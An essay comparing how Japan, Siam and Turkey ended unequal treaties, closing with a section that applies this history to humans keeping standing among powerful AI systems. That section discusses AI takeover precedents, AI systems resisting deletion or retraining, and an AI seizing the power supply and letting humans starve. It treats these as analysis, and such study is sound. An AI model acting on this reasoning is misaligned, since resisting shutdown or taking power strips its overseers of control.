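Westerners did not always want Siam to look modern. At world's fairs Siam liked to show its postal service, its railways and its first modern map, but the organisers at St Louis in 1904 were disappointed with this kind of exhibit because it lacked "national characteristics".

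King Vajiravudh attacked imitation in his essay *Lathi Ao Yang*, whose title *Maha Theera Rachobai Fostering Patriotism Through the Royal Writings of King Vajiravudh* translates as "The Imitation Mania". But Vella (1978) observes in *Chaiyo!*, a study of the king's nationalism, that nobody in Siam imitated the West more than he did. Vajiravudh had spent nine years in England. His slogan of loyalty to nation, religion and king echoed the British "God, King, and Country", and he promoted football to build a national spirit. He wanted women to grow their hair long, partly because every Western book he had read called their short hair odd.

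Vella thinks Vajiravudh was really claiming the right to decide what Siam borrowed. He had reason to guard that right, since a group of young officers had plotted against the absolute monarchy in 1912. Yim-orn, in *King Vajiravudh's Political Conceptual Adaptation for Building Thai Nation*, argues that the king changed the meaning of Western political concepts to prevent a "cult of imitation". This allowed him to treat football as patriotic while still treating a parliament as foreign.

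Vajiravudh was more candid about marriage. He disliked polygamy, but in 1913 he refused to ban it in law while men went on practising it. "Let us not be hypocrites," he wrote. He also feared that a ban would drive his Muslim subjects in the south into British territory, where the English did not interfere with Muslim marriage customs. In 1920 he announced that he would take only one wife, but he wanted an heir and later took several. Siam's family law recognised only one wife from 1935, when the last part of the civil code came into force.

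### Shame and selection

Ayşe Zarakol argues in *After Defeat* (2011) that states like Japan and Turkey accepted the judgement that they were inferior. She takes the idea of stigma from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who studied people who accept the standards by which others look down on them. An Ottoman official who believed that all peoples stood on one scale with Europe at the top had to regard his country's low place as a real failing, and winning equal treaties would not remove his shame. If he had thought the ranking was nonsense, he could have resented it without feeling ashamed.

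Zarakol studies Turkey after the First World War, Japan after the Second and Russia after the Cold War. She finds that all three kept choosing policies partly to show that they belonged among the leading states. She has also linked stigma to Turkey's denial of the Armenian genocide and Japan's difficulty in apologising for its wartime crimes, since admitting such crimes might confirm an old reputation for barbarism.

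There is good evidence that elites absorbed the European scale. Vajiravudh wrote that he detested black teeth. Fukuchi Gen'ichiro, who went to Constantinople in 1873 to study the courts, blamed foreigners' privileges there on the sultan's despotism, as many Europeans did, although Japan had foreign courts too. *How Far Is the Far East to the Near East?* (Karakaya, 2023) says that Fukuchi and many other Japanese saw the Ottomans "through European lenses". *Viewing the Development of Human Society from Asia* (Suzuki, 2012) describes photographs of Japanese men in Western clothes posing beside aboriginal Taiwanese in traditional dress. In Turkey, the historian Afet İnan recalled showing Mustafa Kemal a French schoolbook in 1928 that put the Turks in an inferior "yellow race". By the early 1930s official historians were rejecting that low rank by teaching that Turks from Central Asia had founded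 the first civilizations, but they still ranked peoples on the European scale.

The lasting effects are harder to prove. Turkey joined NATO in 1952, but Soviet pressure over the Straits is enough to explain that. Turkey has been slow to admit to massacres, but so have governments that nobody called barbarous.

Other historians emphasise what the elites chose for themselves. Selim Deringil, whom Palabıyık cites, called the Ottoman adoption of "civilization" a survival tactic. Palabıyık adds that many Ottoman writers did not accept Europe's claim to be the only civilization, since there had been an Islamic one. Winichakul thinks fear of conquest explains too little in Siam. The court liked Western things, and its kings were used to ranking themselves below some rulers and above others. After Europeans defeated China and conquered India, the Siamese put Europe in the place those countries had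 held and tried to keep their own high position in the region.

A borrowed idea could also change meaning in translation. East Asian readers first encountered international law as "the public law of ten thousand countries". According to Watanabe and Shangguan (2018), in *How Did Two Daos Perceive the International Differently?*, "public" in Chinese thought meant something single and universal, so Chinese scholars looked for a universal principle in the new law. In Japan the word meant the authority of the stronger over the weaker, and its meaning depended on the setting. Watanabe and Shangguan think this helped the Japanese accept international law sooner.

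Selective borrowing doesn't refute Zarakol, because people can choose carefully what to adopt and still be ashamed. Chulalongkorn, for example, borrowed selectively when he cleaned his teeth to suit European tastes but kept his many wives.

### Who gained and who paid

Officials, officers and princes decided what to borrow, and on the whole they gained the most. Legal reform created careers for judges and lawyers, and stronger governments could collect more taxes and conscript more soldiers. Japanese farmers paid for much of the early reform through a cash land tax that the government introduced in 1873. Some people outside the elite gained too. Turkey's civil code gave women equal rights in divorce and inheritance. Vella reports that after Siam made primary schooling compulsory, the percentage of girls in school rose from 7 in 1921 to 38 in 1925.

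The reformers also ranked their own people. Bangkok writers divided the less civilized into villagers, whom they considered backward but loyal, and forest peoples, whom they thought beyond improvement. In 1896 the director of Siam's museum department visited London and recommended the Imperial Institute, where British colonies displayed their products, as the model for a national museum. Siam's provinces would fill the role of the colonies and, like them, pay for their own displays. A Japan Foundation note on Winichakul's earlier book, *Siam Mapped*, puts Bangkok's rulers on a par with the colonialists.

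Because of Japan's reforms, the Ainu, the indigenous people of the northern island of Hokkaido, lost most of their land. The government took direct control of the island in 1869, largely to keep Russia out, and hired American advisers to develop it. It treated Ainu hunting grounds as state property and gave much of the land to settlers. In 1871 it banned the tattooing of Ainu girls and the custom of burning a house after a death. Later rules outlawed poisoned arrows and restricted salmon fishing, which left many people hungry. After Japan gave up its claim to Sakhalin in 1875, it moved more than 800 Ainu from there to Hokkaido, where cholera and smallpox killed several hundred of them in the 1880s.

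In March 1899, four months before Japan's revised treaties began to take effect, the government enacted a "protection" law for the Ainu. It offered each household up to about five hectares to farm, but settlers already had most of the best land. Ainu children went to separate schools that taught them in Japanese. Treaty revision did not require any of this. Japanese officials justified it by saying that the Ainu were not yet civilized, much the same argument Europeans had made about the Japanese to justify consular courts in Japan. In 1903 a private pavilion at an exhibition in Osaka displayed Ainu, aboriginal Taiwanese and Okinawans. Okinawans objected to appearing alongside the other two groups, whom they considered less civilized. Siamese officials planned to house tribal people at a national exhibition in Bangkok in 1926, but dropped the plan for lack of money.

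In northern Siam, the treaties helped Bangkok take control. The princes of Chiang Mai and neighbouring states had governed their own lands and sent tribute to Bangkok. They leased teak forests to British subjects from Burma, sometimes leasing the same forest twice, and Britain expected Bangkok to settle the disputes. Treaties of 1874 and 1883 gave Bangkok's judges and officials a permanent role in Chiang Mai. Over the next twenty years, Bangkok's commissioners took over the forests, the taxes and most of the government, and put the princes on salaries.

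Farmers near Chiang Mai rebelled against new taxes in 1889. In July 1902 Shans, many of them from British Burma, seized the northern town of Phrae and killed the Siamese commissioner and other officials. Bangkok sent troops under Surasakmontri, who had written in 1889 that forest peoples probably could not absorb progress even if a country kindly tried to help them. The prince of Phrae fled to French Laos, and Bangkok abolished his throne. The last prince of Chiang Mai kept his title until he died in 1939, and the government appointed no successor.

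## What historians think secured recognition

Historians have proposed at least six explanations for why Siam, Japan and Turkey succeeded when so many other states did not. Some of these are compatible because they explain different results. One result was survival, which meant that no foreign power annexed the country or took over its foreign relations. Siam kept its independence from Britain and France, for example, while the princes of Chiang Mai lost their state to Siam. Another result was legal equality, which meant closing the consular courts and regaining control of the tariff. Siam survived under its unequal treaties for more than eighty years before the last consuls gave up their powers. Social equality, in which foreigners treated a country's people as they treated Europeans, was harder to win than either. Japan had legal equality by 1911, but the United States still kept Japanese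 labourers out.

### The standard as an entrance test

Gerrit Gong argues in his 1984 book that states entered international society by meeting a standard of civilization. In his account, the standard served European governments, which wanted their subjects to be safe abroad, and European jurists, who wanted a rule for deciding which countries had full legal rights. A state was admitted only once it met the standard. If Gong is right, no state should have met the standard and stayed outside, or got in without meeting it.

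Nobody at the time could say which states had met the standard of civilization. Lai found no agreement in the jurists' textbooks. T. J. Lawrence thought it difficult to define the exact amount of civilization a state needed, and later wrote that the powers had to judge each case on its merits. In 1905 Lassa Oppenheim required only that a state be civilized and in constant contact with the members of international society. The jurists also disagreed about procedure. T. A. Walker required "regular recognition" without explaining it, while W. E. Hall thought a state could join without any express act of accession. Lai concludes that there was a shared way of talking about civilization but no standard, and that each state gained admission through its own negotiations.

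If the powers could always find another defect, Gong's explanation cannot be proved wrong, since any state they admitted had by definition qualified. But some of the demands made in the name of civilization were definite. Becker Lorca, in *Mestizo International Law*, describes what happened after Ueno Kagenori spoke to international lawyers at Frankfurt in 1878, at a meeting where Guo Songtao, China's minister to Britain and France, also spoke. David Dudley Field, an American law reformer, said that consular courts had to stay until there was "something like a parity of civilisation" between East and West. He mentioned crucifixion in Japan and torture he had seen in China. Ueno did not dispute that there was a standard, but he denied that Japan fell below it, answering that Japan had abolished crucifixion.

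### Courts that foreigners could rely on

Kayaoglu (2007), in *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty*, compared Japan with China and argued that neither power nor culture explains when Western governments gave up their courts in these countries. In his view, they did so once the country had a state legal system with codes and a single hierarchy of courts. Such a system made property rights clearer and trade cheaper, and gave foreign governments one authority to hold responsible. His later book added the Ottoman Empire. Evidence against his argument would be a state that had such a system but could not end the foreign courts, or one that ended them without such a system.

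Kayaoglu argues against power as the explanation partly on the grounds that Western governments rarely used extraterritoriality to compete with one another. He writes that they presented a united front at conferences in Tokyo in 1882, Washington in 1921 and Lausanne in 1923. They were less united outside these conferences. For example, Soviet Russia accepted the end of the capitulations in 1921, and the United States settled with Siam four years before Britain and France did.

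Kayaoglu also says Japan effectively imposed its own jurisdiction over Japanese people in Korea and China only after foreign courts had left Japan. He takes this as a sign that extraterritoriality was a privilege of civilized states. But Korea had granted Japan that jurisdiction in 1876, when British consuls were still trying Britons in Yokohama.

Berchtold objects instead that Kayaoglu's three countries succeeded for three separate reasons, and that leaving out strategy and culture was bound to give unsatisfying answers. He also points out that historians have done little research on the daily work of consular courts. Existing studies show that some courts worked well enough to attract local people, while corrupt or incompetent consuls made others useless. Foreign merchants may therefore have lost less when a consular court closed than the diplomatic correspondence suggests.

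### Armies and rival powers

Some people at the time thought law mattered very little. Lai recounts a dinner that Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, gave for the Iwakura mission in March 1873. Bismarck told his guests that great powers followed the law of nations when it suited them and used force when it did not. Five years later Fukuzawa wrote that a hundred volumes of international law were worth less than a cannon.

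Modern realists, who explain states' actions by their power and their fear of one another, similarly argue that a government gets its way when others cannot safely refuse, or when two rivals would each rather see it independent than in the other's hands. Miyazaki lists Japan's growing strength and Britain's worry about Russia among the usual explanations for Japan's rise.

The realists' appeal to power cannot explain which states had to accept foreign courts in the first place, though it may do better at explaining which states escaped them. The Latin American republics were weak but never had consular courts. Such courts operated throughout the Ottoman Empire, even though it could still field a large army in the 1870s.

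### Lawyers from outside Europe

Becker Lorca (2010), in *Universal International Law*, attributes recognition to jurists from Latin America and from states such as Japan and the Ottoman Empire, who studied European law and then used its own categories to argue for equality. *Agency, Universality, and the Politics of International Legal History* (2010), a response to his article, describes Japanese lawyers going through the standard of civilization item by item to show that Japan had working courts, professional judges and codified law. It also cites Etienne Carathéodory, an Ottoman lawyer and diplomat of Greek descent, who used the standard to question pan-Islamism.

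Becker Lorca ends his account in 1933 with the Montevideo Convention, an agreement among American states. It defined a state by its population, territory, government and capacity to deal with other states, and did not mention civilization. His account explains how the rules changed for everyone better than why one country escaped them before another. Japan, for example, had been free of consular courts since 1899, thirty-four years before the convention.

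The main evidence against Becker Lorca is that other countries' skilled lawyers failed, and some of it comes from his own book. China's foreign office recruited Wu Tingfang, who had qualified as an English barrister, and later Wellington Koo, who had studied at Columbia University and advised the Chinese delegation in Paris in 1919, but China's attempts to end the unequal treaties failed until the Second World War. The Ottoman legal advisers had no more success. John Westlake, whose opinions helped Japan over the *Kowshing*, wrote in 1894 that Turkey could benefit from European international law only as far as the "plain facts" allowed, and that its admission could not change a law that belonged to the European peoples.

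An essay on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that this kind of history is still partly Eurocentric, because Japan was also responding to an older East Asian hierarchy of states.

### Whether Japan was sovereign all along

Howland (2018), in *Territorial Foundations of the Sovereign State in East Asia*, rejects the question of how Japan gained admission because he thinks it was a sovereign state from the start. He argues that the older natural-law view survived through the nineteenth century and covered China as well as Japan. The powers' behaviour supports him. No European explorer claimed Japan as empty land, and the powers wanted treaties, which only a sovereign could sign. Most statesmen ignored this difficulty, but Hall saw it and judged European treaties with China and Japan illegitimate because he considered neither country civilized. Howland points out that on this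 reasoning China's cession of Hong Kong to Britain was void.

Howland's *International Law and Japanese Sovereignty* (2016) argues that the standard of civilization was political rhetoric that the powers used to resist treaty revision. According to Fisher's 2017 review, Howland thinks the powers mainly wanted courts that would protect foreign business. Japan held them to the letter of the treaties and kept their merchants out of the interior, which gave the powers their own reason to renegotiate. Japan also joined bodies such as the Universal Postal Union, whose members included both states and colonies, and this helped it keep control of its telegraphs.

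Zachmann (2018), in *Japan’s Early Practice of International Law, 1870–1907*, agrees that Japan was active from early on. But he says a legal right was of little use without military power and the other side's willingness to respect it, and that Japan lacked the power until about 1900. He also regrets that Howland leaves out the treaty Japan forced on Korea in 1876.

If Japan and China were both sovereign throughout, sovereignty cannot explain why the British courts closed in Japan in 1899 but in China only in 1943. Howland's account of how Japan bargained is more useful for explaining this difference than his claim about Japan's status.

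### The king of Siam abroad

Siam is hard for realists to explain because it had little military force. Englehart (2010) thinks in *Representing civilization* that the royal family secured Siam's place by behaving in ways that European royalty recognised. Upper-class Europeans cared about rank as well as race, so a king with good English and good manners could get them to see him primarily as a king.

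When Chulalongkorn toured British India in 1872, he and his party kept their shoes on at the Shwedagon Pagoda in Rangoon, although Siamese people normally took them off in a temple. Englehart thinks they wanted to show their British escort that they were not like the Burmese. In 1897 the tsar received Chulalongkorn "like a brother", wrote him letters of introduction to other monarchs and pressed the French government to meet him. London newspapers praised his English and his knowledge of botany.

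Englehart compares Siam with Burma. King Mindon of Burma bought steamships, hired foreign advisers, built factories and reformed his administration. In 1872 he too sent a mission to Europe, but its leaders were commoners in Burmese dress, and the chief envoy spoke no English. They met chambers of commerce all over Great Britain but few people of rank. Britain continued to deal with Burma through the government of India, and in 1886 it annexed what was left of the country.

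Siam got its own legation in London in 1880, which kept the government of India out of its affairs. The British consul-general in Bangkok, Palgrave, had offered the legation without permission, apparently because he hoped for promotion to minister. The British government changed while the Foreign Office was working out what he had done. By then the Siamese foreign minister, a half-brother of the king, was on his way to London, and the Foreign Office decided it could not disown the offer.

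The Palgrave affair fits Englehart's argument, but it also suggests that Siam was lucky. The comparison with Burma is also somewhat unfair, because Mindon's envoys had a much harder task than Siam's. Britain had taken the Burmese coast by 1853 and treated the rest of the kingdom as a dependency.

Englehart also argues against the view that Siam survived as a buffer. By 1896, British Burma and French Laos already shared a border on the upper Mekong, and talks on creating a buffer state there had failed. Many people read the Anglo-French declaration of that year as a plan to partition Siam outside the central valley. These are good reasons not to call the declaration a guarantee. However, Chulalongkorn's charm did not stop France from taking more land in 1904 and 1907.

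### The cases compared

The table lists Japan, the Ottoman Empire, Turkey and Siam alongside three other countries. "Powers with a veto" means governments that could keep their legal privileges by refusing to sign.

| Case | Codes completed | War won or joined | Ally, or rivals to play on | Powers with a veto | Consular courts ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1899 | None before the treaty of 1894; beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905 | Britain worried about Russia; allied with Britain from 1902 | About 15 | 1899 |
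| Ottoman Empire | Most by 1880, family law in 1917 | On the winning side in 1856, the losing side in 1918 | Britain and France in 1856, Germany in 1914 | 15 | 1914, but restored after the defeat of 1918 |
| Turkey | 1926 | Beat Greece in 1922 | Soviet Russia; the Allies were divided | The Allies at Lausanne, none of them ready to fight | 1923 |
| Siam | 1935 | Joined the Allies in 1917 | Britain and France as rivals; American support | 12 in the 1920s | Consuls' last powers ended in 1937–39 |
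| China | 1929–35 | Joined the Allies in 1917 and 1941 | Britain and the United States against Japan | About 19 at the peak | 1943 for Britain and the United States |
| Hawaii | Penal code 1850, civil code 1859 | None | Britain, France and the United States as rivals | None by the 1860s | Had none, though early treaties gave consuls a say in choosing juries |
| Ethiopia | Penal code 1930, no civil code | Beat Italy in 1896 | Britain, France and Italy as rivals | France and the powers that claimed the same terms | 1936, by conquest |

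Military victory cannot explain Japan's legal equality, because Britain signed the treaty of 1894 before the war with China began. The books Ariga and Takahashi wrote for European jurists cannot explain it either, since they also came after the treaty. Royal and social display had already failed, as the years of dancing at the Rokumeikan ended in 1887 without a treaty. Kayaoglu's explanation still holds if it is changed to say that Britain accepted working courts and a promise to finish the codes, then held Japan to that promise. Howland's point about access to the interior also holds.

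Turkey in 1923 is the opposite case. The Allies gave up their courts there three years before the new civil code, while polygamy was still legal and after the state had destroyed much of its Armenian population. No version of Gong's standard accounts for that. Turkish law had also changed little since the Treaty of Sèvres in 1920, and Turkey's military victory explains why the Allies changed their terms in those three years. Kayaoglu could reply that the Ottoman reforms had made Turkish courts good enough by 1923, which may be true, but that doesn't explain the change in terms.

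Siam between 1925 and 1938 fits Kayaoglu's argument best. It had won no war of its own, and the treaties tied the end of the consuls' powers to the dates of its legal codes. The last step still came about three years early, after the government gave notice that it was leaving the treaties. Rivalry between Britain and France gave Siam chances to bargain, as it had since 1907. Becker Lorca's argument applies if it can include Francis Sayre, an American professor employed by Siam who did much of the persuading. Englehart's does not cover this period, because Chulalongkorn died in 1910 and the government that signed the last treaties had come to power through a coup against royal rule.

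None of the six explanations covers all three cases. A country's legal system seems to have mattered most when the powers were free to refuse and wanted a reason to agree. A foreign secretary could point to it when justifying the agreement to merchants who would lose their court. By 1923 the Allies were unwilling to accept the consequences of refusing, and the state of Turkish law mattered much less.

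### China, Hawaii and Ethiopia

China had as much reason as Japan to resent foreign courts. Kayaoglu describes the case of Henry Demenil, an American who killed a Tibetan lama while travelling through a Chinese village. The American court in Shanghai acquitted him in 1907, partly on the grounds that the thin mountain air had upset his nerves.

An international commission reported in 1926 that Chinese justice was not yet good enough for the foreign powers to give up their courts in China. The Nationalist government issued a civil code between 1929 and 1931, and by June 1931 British and Chinese negotiators had drafted a treaty. In September Japan invaded Manchuria, and the talks lapsed. Britain and the United States gave up their courts in January 1943. By then they needed China as an ally, and Japanese troops held Shanghai and most of the other ports where the courts had sat.

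Kayaoglu thinks the legal reforms gave the British and Americans the confidence to do this. Berchtold replies that China was fighting for its survival by then, and notes that Kayaoglu admits a strategic motive. The reforms probably explain why there was a draft in 1931, but they cannot explain the twelve-year delay or the decision to act in the middle of a war, since the Chinese courts had not suddenly improved in 1942.

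By the 1850s, Hawaii had treaties with the main powers on roughly equal terms, which Japan and Siam spent decades seeking. Its king had granted a constitution in 1840, most of its people had become Protestants, and Britain and France had jointly recognised its independence in 1843. Under a treaty of 1871, Hawaiians could even claim the same legal privileges in Japan as Europeans.

Hawaii had met the standard and won recognition half a century before the United States annexed it, but legal equality had not given it an army or an ally that would fight for it. In January 1893 a group of mostly American and European residents overthrew Queen Liliuokalani while American sailors and marines stood by in Honolulu. President Grover Cleveland thought the coup wrong and would not annex the islands, but he did not restore the queen. Native Hawaiians collected more than 21,000 signatures against annexation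 in 1897. Japan protested to Washington that June but withdrew its protest in December. The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898, during its war with Spain.

At Adwa on 1 March 1896, the army of Emperor Menelik II routed an invading Italian force, and Italy recognised Ethiopian independence that October. Britain and France sent missions to negotiate with Menelik. Victory did not bring legal equality, though. In a 1908 treaty with France, Ethiopia agreed to exempt French citizens largely from the authority of its judges until Ethiopian law matched Europe's, and other powers claimed the same terms.

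Ethiopia joined the League of Nations in 1923 after promising to work towards ending slavery. Becker Lorca includes its regent, Ras Tafari, among the non-Western leaders who took their cases to international bodies. In 1926 Ras Tafari complained to the League about a British and Italian plan to divide economic influence in his country, and both governments denied that they intended to force it on him. As Emperor Haile Selassie, he granted a constitution in 1931 that drew on Japan's.

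Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. The League declared Italy the aggressor and imposed sanctions that left out oil. Britain and France wanted Italian help against Germany and would not go to war. The Italians used poison gas and took Addis Ababa in May 1936. Ethiopia had once defeated Italy, had a new constitution and belonged to the League, but it had few modern weapons. It recovered its independence in 1941, when British and Ethiopian forces drove the Italians out.

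### The reformers who disappeared

Kayaoglu lists sixteen countries where Britain once had extraterritorial courts. The courts ended by negotiation in Japan, Turkey, Iran, Siam and China, and in the other eleven because an imperial power took the country over. France occupied Algeria, Tunis and Madagascar, for example, and Japan annexed Korea. Once a colonial government had full jurisdiction, the other powers gave up their claims.

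Several of the eleven had also tried reform. Tunis issued a written constitution in 1861. Madagascar's queen became a Christian in 1869, and her government published a code of 305 articles in 1881. Egypt had its mixed courts for seven years before British troops arrived in 1882. Korea modernised its courts in the 1890s and joined the Geneva Convention. Burma, which is not on the list, acquired factories and steamships under King Mindon.

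Reform was not enough to keep a country independent. Japan, Siam and Turkey wrote codes, hired advisers and kept their independence, but Madagascar and Korea did many of the same things and lost theirs. A historian who studies only the first three could easily conclude that the codes and advisers saved them. Reform may not even have improved the odds of survival very much, although nobody can tell from Kayaoglu's list, which does not record how far each country had reformed.

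The three countries that Kayaoglu examines closely in his book are all among the five where negotiation succeeded. That choice is reasonable for his question, which is when the courts closed in countries that lasted long enough to negotiate, but it is a poor basis for advising a country that might soon be invaded. Englehart at least looks at a country that failed. He also cites David Strang's finding that countries with European treaties were less likely to become colonies, though European governments may have signed treaties mostly with countries that were already hard to conquer.

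A country's location and when a foreign power wanted it probably mattered more to its survival than its laws did. Siam bordered two empires that distrusted each other. By 1905 Korea faced only one power, and Hawaii was in much the same position by 1898. Reform helped governments collect taxes, pay soldiers and govern their borders, which must have made their countries harder to conquer. But it could also create new dangers. Egypt and Tunis borrowed heavily in Europe to modernize, and their debts gave the lenders' governments a reason to intervene.

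### Kings and labourers

The explanations for legal equality do little to explain how foreigners treated people from these countries. Miyazaki warns that Japan's high rank did not bring it equal treatment, and the exclusion laws in Australia and the United States support her point. Zarakol's argument is about lasting shame, which no treaty could settle either.

Englehart comes closest to explaining social acceptance, but only for a few people. Siamese princes went to English schools and dined with the British royal family because they were princes. This regard for rank excluded ordinary Siamese, and it did not end racism even towards royalty. At a dinner in England in 1881, the Prince of Wales insisted that King Kalakaua of Hawaii take precedence over the German crown prince. When the crown prince objected, the Prince of Wales replied that "the brute" was either a king or, using a racial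 slur, a man who had no business being there.

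## Whether humans could gain standing among AI systems by similar routes

Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire petitioned governments made up of other humans. Some writers on artificial intelligence ask what would happen to people if AI systems held most economic and military power. Suppose many such systems existed, with different goals, and dealt with one another by rules, as European states did. Humans might keep their homes and governments but lack standing, meaning that the systems would not treat them as a party whose rights count and who can assert them. The question is whether humans could become a party to the rules.

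That situation may never arise. In 2026 humans own the computers that AI systems run on, and human parliaments and courts make the law.

Several writers have used the history of empires to think about relations between humans and AI. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, examined how a few Spaniards and Portuguese came to dominate large regions within years. Their technical lead was modest, but they found local factions willing to help them against the ruling power. He warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. Critics pointed out that smallpox had wrecked the societies the Spaniards defeated. Lobo, in *The Silicon Conquistadors*, also compares humanity with colonised peoples, and stresses how unequal humans and AI would be in science, knowledge and data.

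These comparisons are mainly with peoples who lost, whereas Japan, Siam and Turkey kept their independence. The comparisons with them below are inferences from their history, and neither Kokotajlo nor Lobo makes them.

The gap between humans and AI systems might be too wide for any of this history to apply. In *Ant-Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines ants that had been able to align humans with their interests, to argue that a superintelligent AI would have options humans could not imagine. The gap between Japan and Europe was much smaller, since a Japanese officer could learn to use a French manual in a few years. But humans have an advantage that real ants never had, because they build the AI systems and train them largely on human writing.

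### Catching up by enhancement

Japan defeated Russia in 1905, 37 years after its new government took power. It could buy battleships from British yards because its sailors could work British guns as well as Englishmen could. Its rivals were improving too, but no faster than human organisations usually do. People hoping to catch up with AI systems by enhancing their own abilities would need similar conditions.

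Brain–computer interfaces read signals from the brain and turn them into commands. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024. By September 2025 it had implanted twelve people with severe paralysis, who can move a cursor or play a game by thinking about it. In 2023 two research teams in California used implants to turn attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of ordinary conversation. This is a great benefit to people who cannot speak, but healthy people can already do the same things with a keyboard and their voice. A faster connection to a computer also would not make a person think faster.

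Genetic selection works on the next generation. Some American companies now rank embryos from fertility treatment by predicted intelligence. In 2019 a team led by the Israeli geneticist Shai Carmi estimated that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Companies have since claimed larger gains, but even if they are right, a child born in 2026 will not turn eighteen until 2044.

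Brain emulation, which means running a copy of a particular brain on a computer, would make the largest difference but is the furthest away. In 2024 researchers published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. In 2025 another group published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, and a wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how the connections change as the animal learns.

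AI has moved much faster. In March 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that the best model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, with a success rate of about 50%. According to METR's *June 2026 Progress Report* (2026), agents could by then complete some tasks that would take humans weeks. The two figures measure slightly different things, so they don't give an exact rate of progress, but the fifteen months between them is less time than a brain implant trial usually takes.

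AI might also speed up human enhancement. Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems would have reason to invest in brain–computer interfaces if these let people do work that the systems would pay for. British shipyards similarly built warships for Japan, a future great power, because Japan paid them. But even if AI systems designed implants faster, it would still take ten years to learn whether an implant was safe after ten years in someone's head. A state that bought battleships also had to crew them. If people relied on AI systems to think and fight for them, they would have the use of the systems' abilities but would not become more capable themselves.

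A less ambitious aim would be to ensure that AI systems would lose a lot by attacking humans. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can then expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. Humans would not need a perfect off-switch to keep the expected losses from war high. Salib and Goldstein mention one that worked only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if humans were losing.

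Turkey is a closer match for this strategy than Japan. At Lausanne it faced countries that together were far stronger, but none was willing to fight another war. Salib and Goldstein think that carrying out a threat against the chip factories would hurt humans only modestly, because most ordinary computing runs on other hardware. But the harm would grow as more of the economy came to depend on AI, and a threat to wreck one's own economy is hard to believe.

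### Contracts between humans and AI systems

Japan and Siam wrote legal codes partly so that foreigners could rely on their courts. Salib, a law professor at Houston, and Goldstein, a philosopher in Hong Kong, similarly want humans and AIs to be able to rely on courts in their dealings with each other. But in their proposal, humans are the existing members and AI systems are the newcomers seeking admission.

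They are concerned with AI systems about as capable as people, able to make long-term plans, and with goals that differ from ours. Under present law such a system is property. Its owner can delete it or retrain it to have other goals, which gives it a reason to resist, and its resistance gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein represent the result with invented payoffs:

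| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | 5,000 for humans, 0 for the AI |
| Humans leave the AI alone | 0 for humans, 5,000 for the AI | 3,000 each |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

A peace treaty would not help much, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein expect small contracts to work better. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and either party could sue if the other did not deliver. AIs would also need the right to own property, so that they could keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them. Corporations already have all these rights.

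In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade. After 1,667 trades, each has gained more than the 5,000 available from a successful attack, and an attack would have ended the trading.

This calculation gives a trade in the distant future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting the future would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that holds only if the discount is small. With their numbers, if each trade counts for 0.06 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades adds up to no more than 5,000. A constant risk that trading will soon end has the same effect as a discount. An AI that expected to become strong enough to win safely next year might therefore see little reason to value trade in the decades after that.

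Salib and Goldstein also acknowledge that once trade is possible, both peace and war are stable outcomes, because each side still wants to attack first if it expects an attack. They think giving AIs rights early, while humans could still refuse, would show that humans meant to cooperate.

They are less confident in a simple promise not to switch AIs off. Keeping it would burden humans without benefiting them, so AIs would have good reason to doubt it. The 1856 guarantee of Ottoman territory had the same weakness. Japan's 1894 treaty with Britain was more reliable because both sides gained from it.

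### What humans could sell

If AI systems became the stronger party, humans would need the same argument to work in their favour. The systems would have to find trading with people more profitable than robbing them. An AI that was better than people at every job might still hire them, for the same reason a busy tax lawyer hires an accountant. In Salib and Goldstein's example, the lawyer earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in fees by doing so, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it, although the accountant takes twice as long.

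An AI's scarce resource would probably be chips or energy rather than time. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, since people do not need advanced chips to live, but hiring them would make no sense if it were short of energy, because keeping people alive uses energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do best to take the world's power supply and let humans starve.

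Their argument implies that people who had their brains emulated to keep pace with AI systems might lose the one thing that made them cheap to employ, which is that human bodies don't need chips. An emulated person would run on computers, and so would use the resource that an AI short of chips most needed.

There is evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the parties in these cases were roughly equal in ability, and neither could easily have replaced the other. Hawaii had good laws and treaties and sold nearly all its sugar to the United States, but the United States still annexed it.

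Property without political power can also be fragile. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of foreigners who cannot vote, and that governments rarely tax them so heavily that their property becomes worthless, since everyone would lose from it. People might live in the same way under AI rule. But a footnote in the same paper describes how the Inquisition in Portugal seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent even though this drove away trade, and the king could do little to stop it.

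None of this would help once an AI was powerful enough to defeat humans without loss to itself and had no use for their work. It would have no reason to honour a contract with them. If the first systems to be candidates for rights are that strong, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." They expect that an AI would have to be very powerful to reach this point, and that contracts could preserve peace for a long time before it did. That could mean decades or only a few years, depending on the pace of AI progress, which their model does not cover.

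### Whether AI systems would need law

The economist Robin Hanson has compared the human future with retiring to a foreign country. Retirees have few skills to offer and mainly need the country to respect their property. Hanson thought that if AI systems used the same law with humans as with each other, people could live comfortably on what they owned.

The computer engineer Wei Dai quoted Hanson in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) and disagreed, arguing that two AIs might merge their goals and act as one agent. If they could, they would not need laws to keep the peace between them, so there would be no such laws to protect humans.

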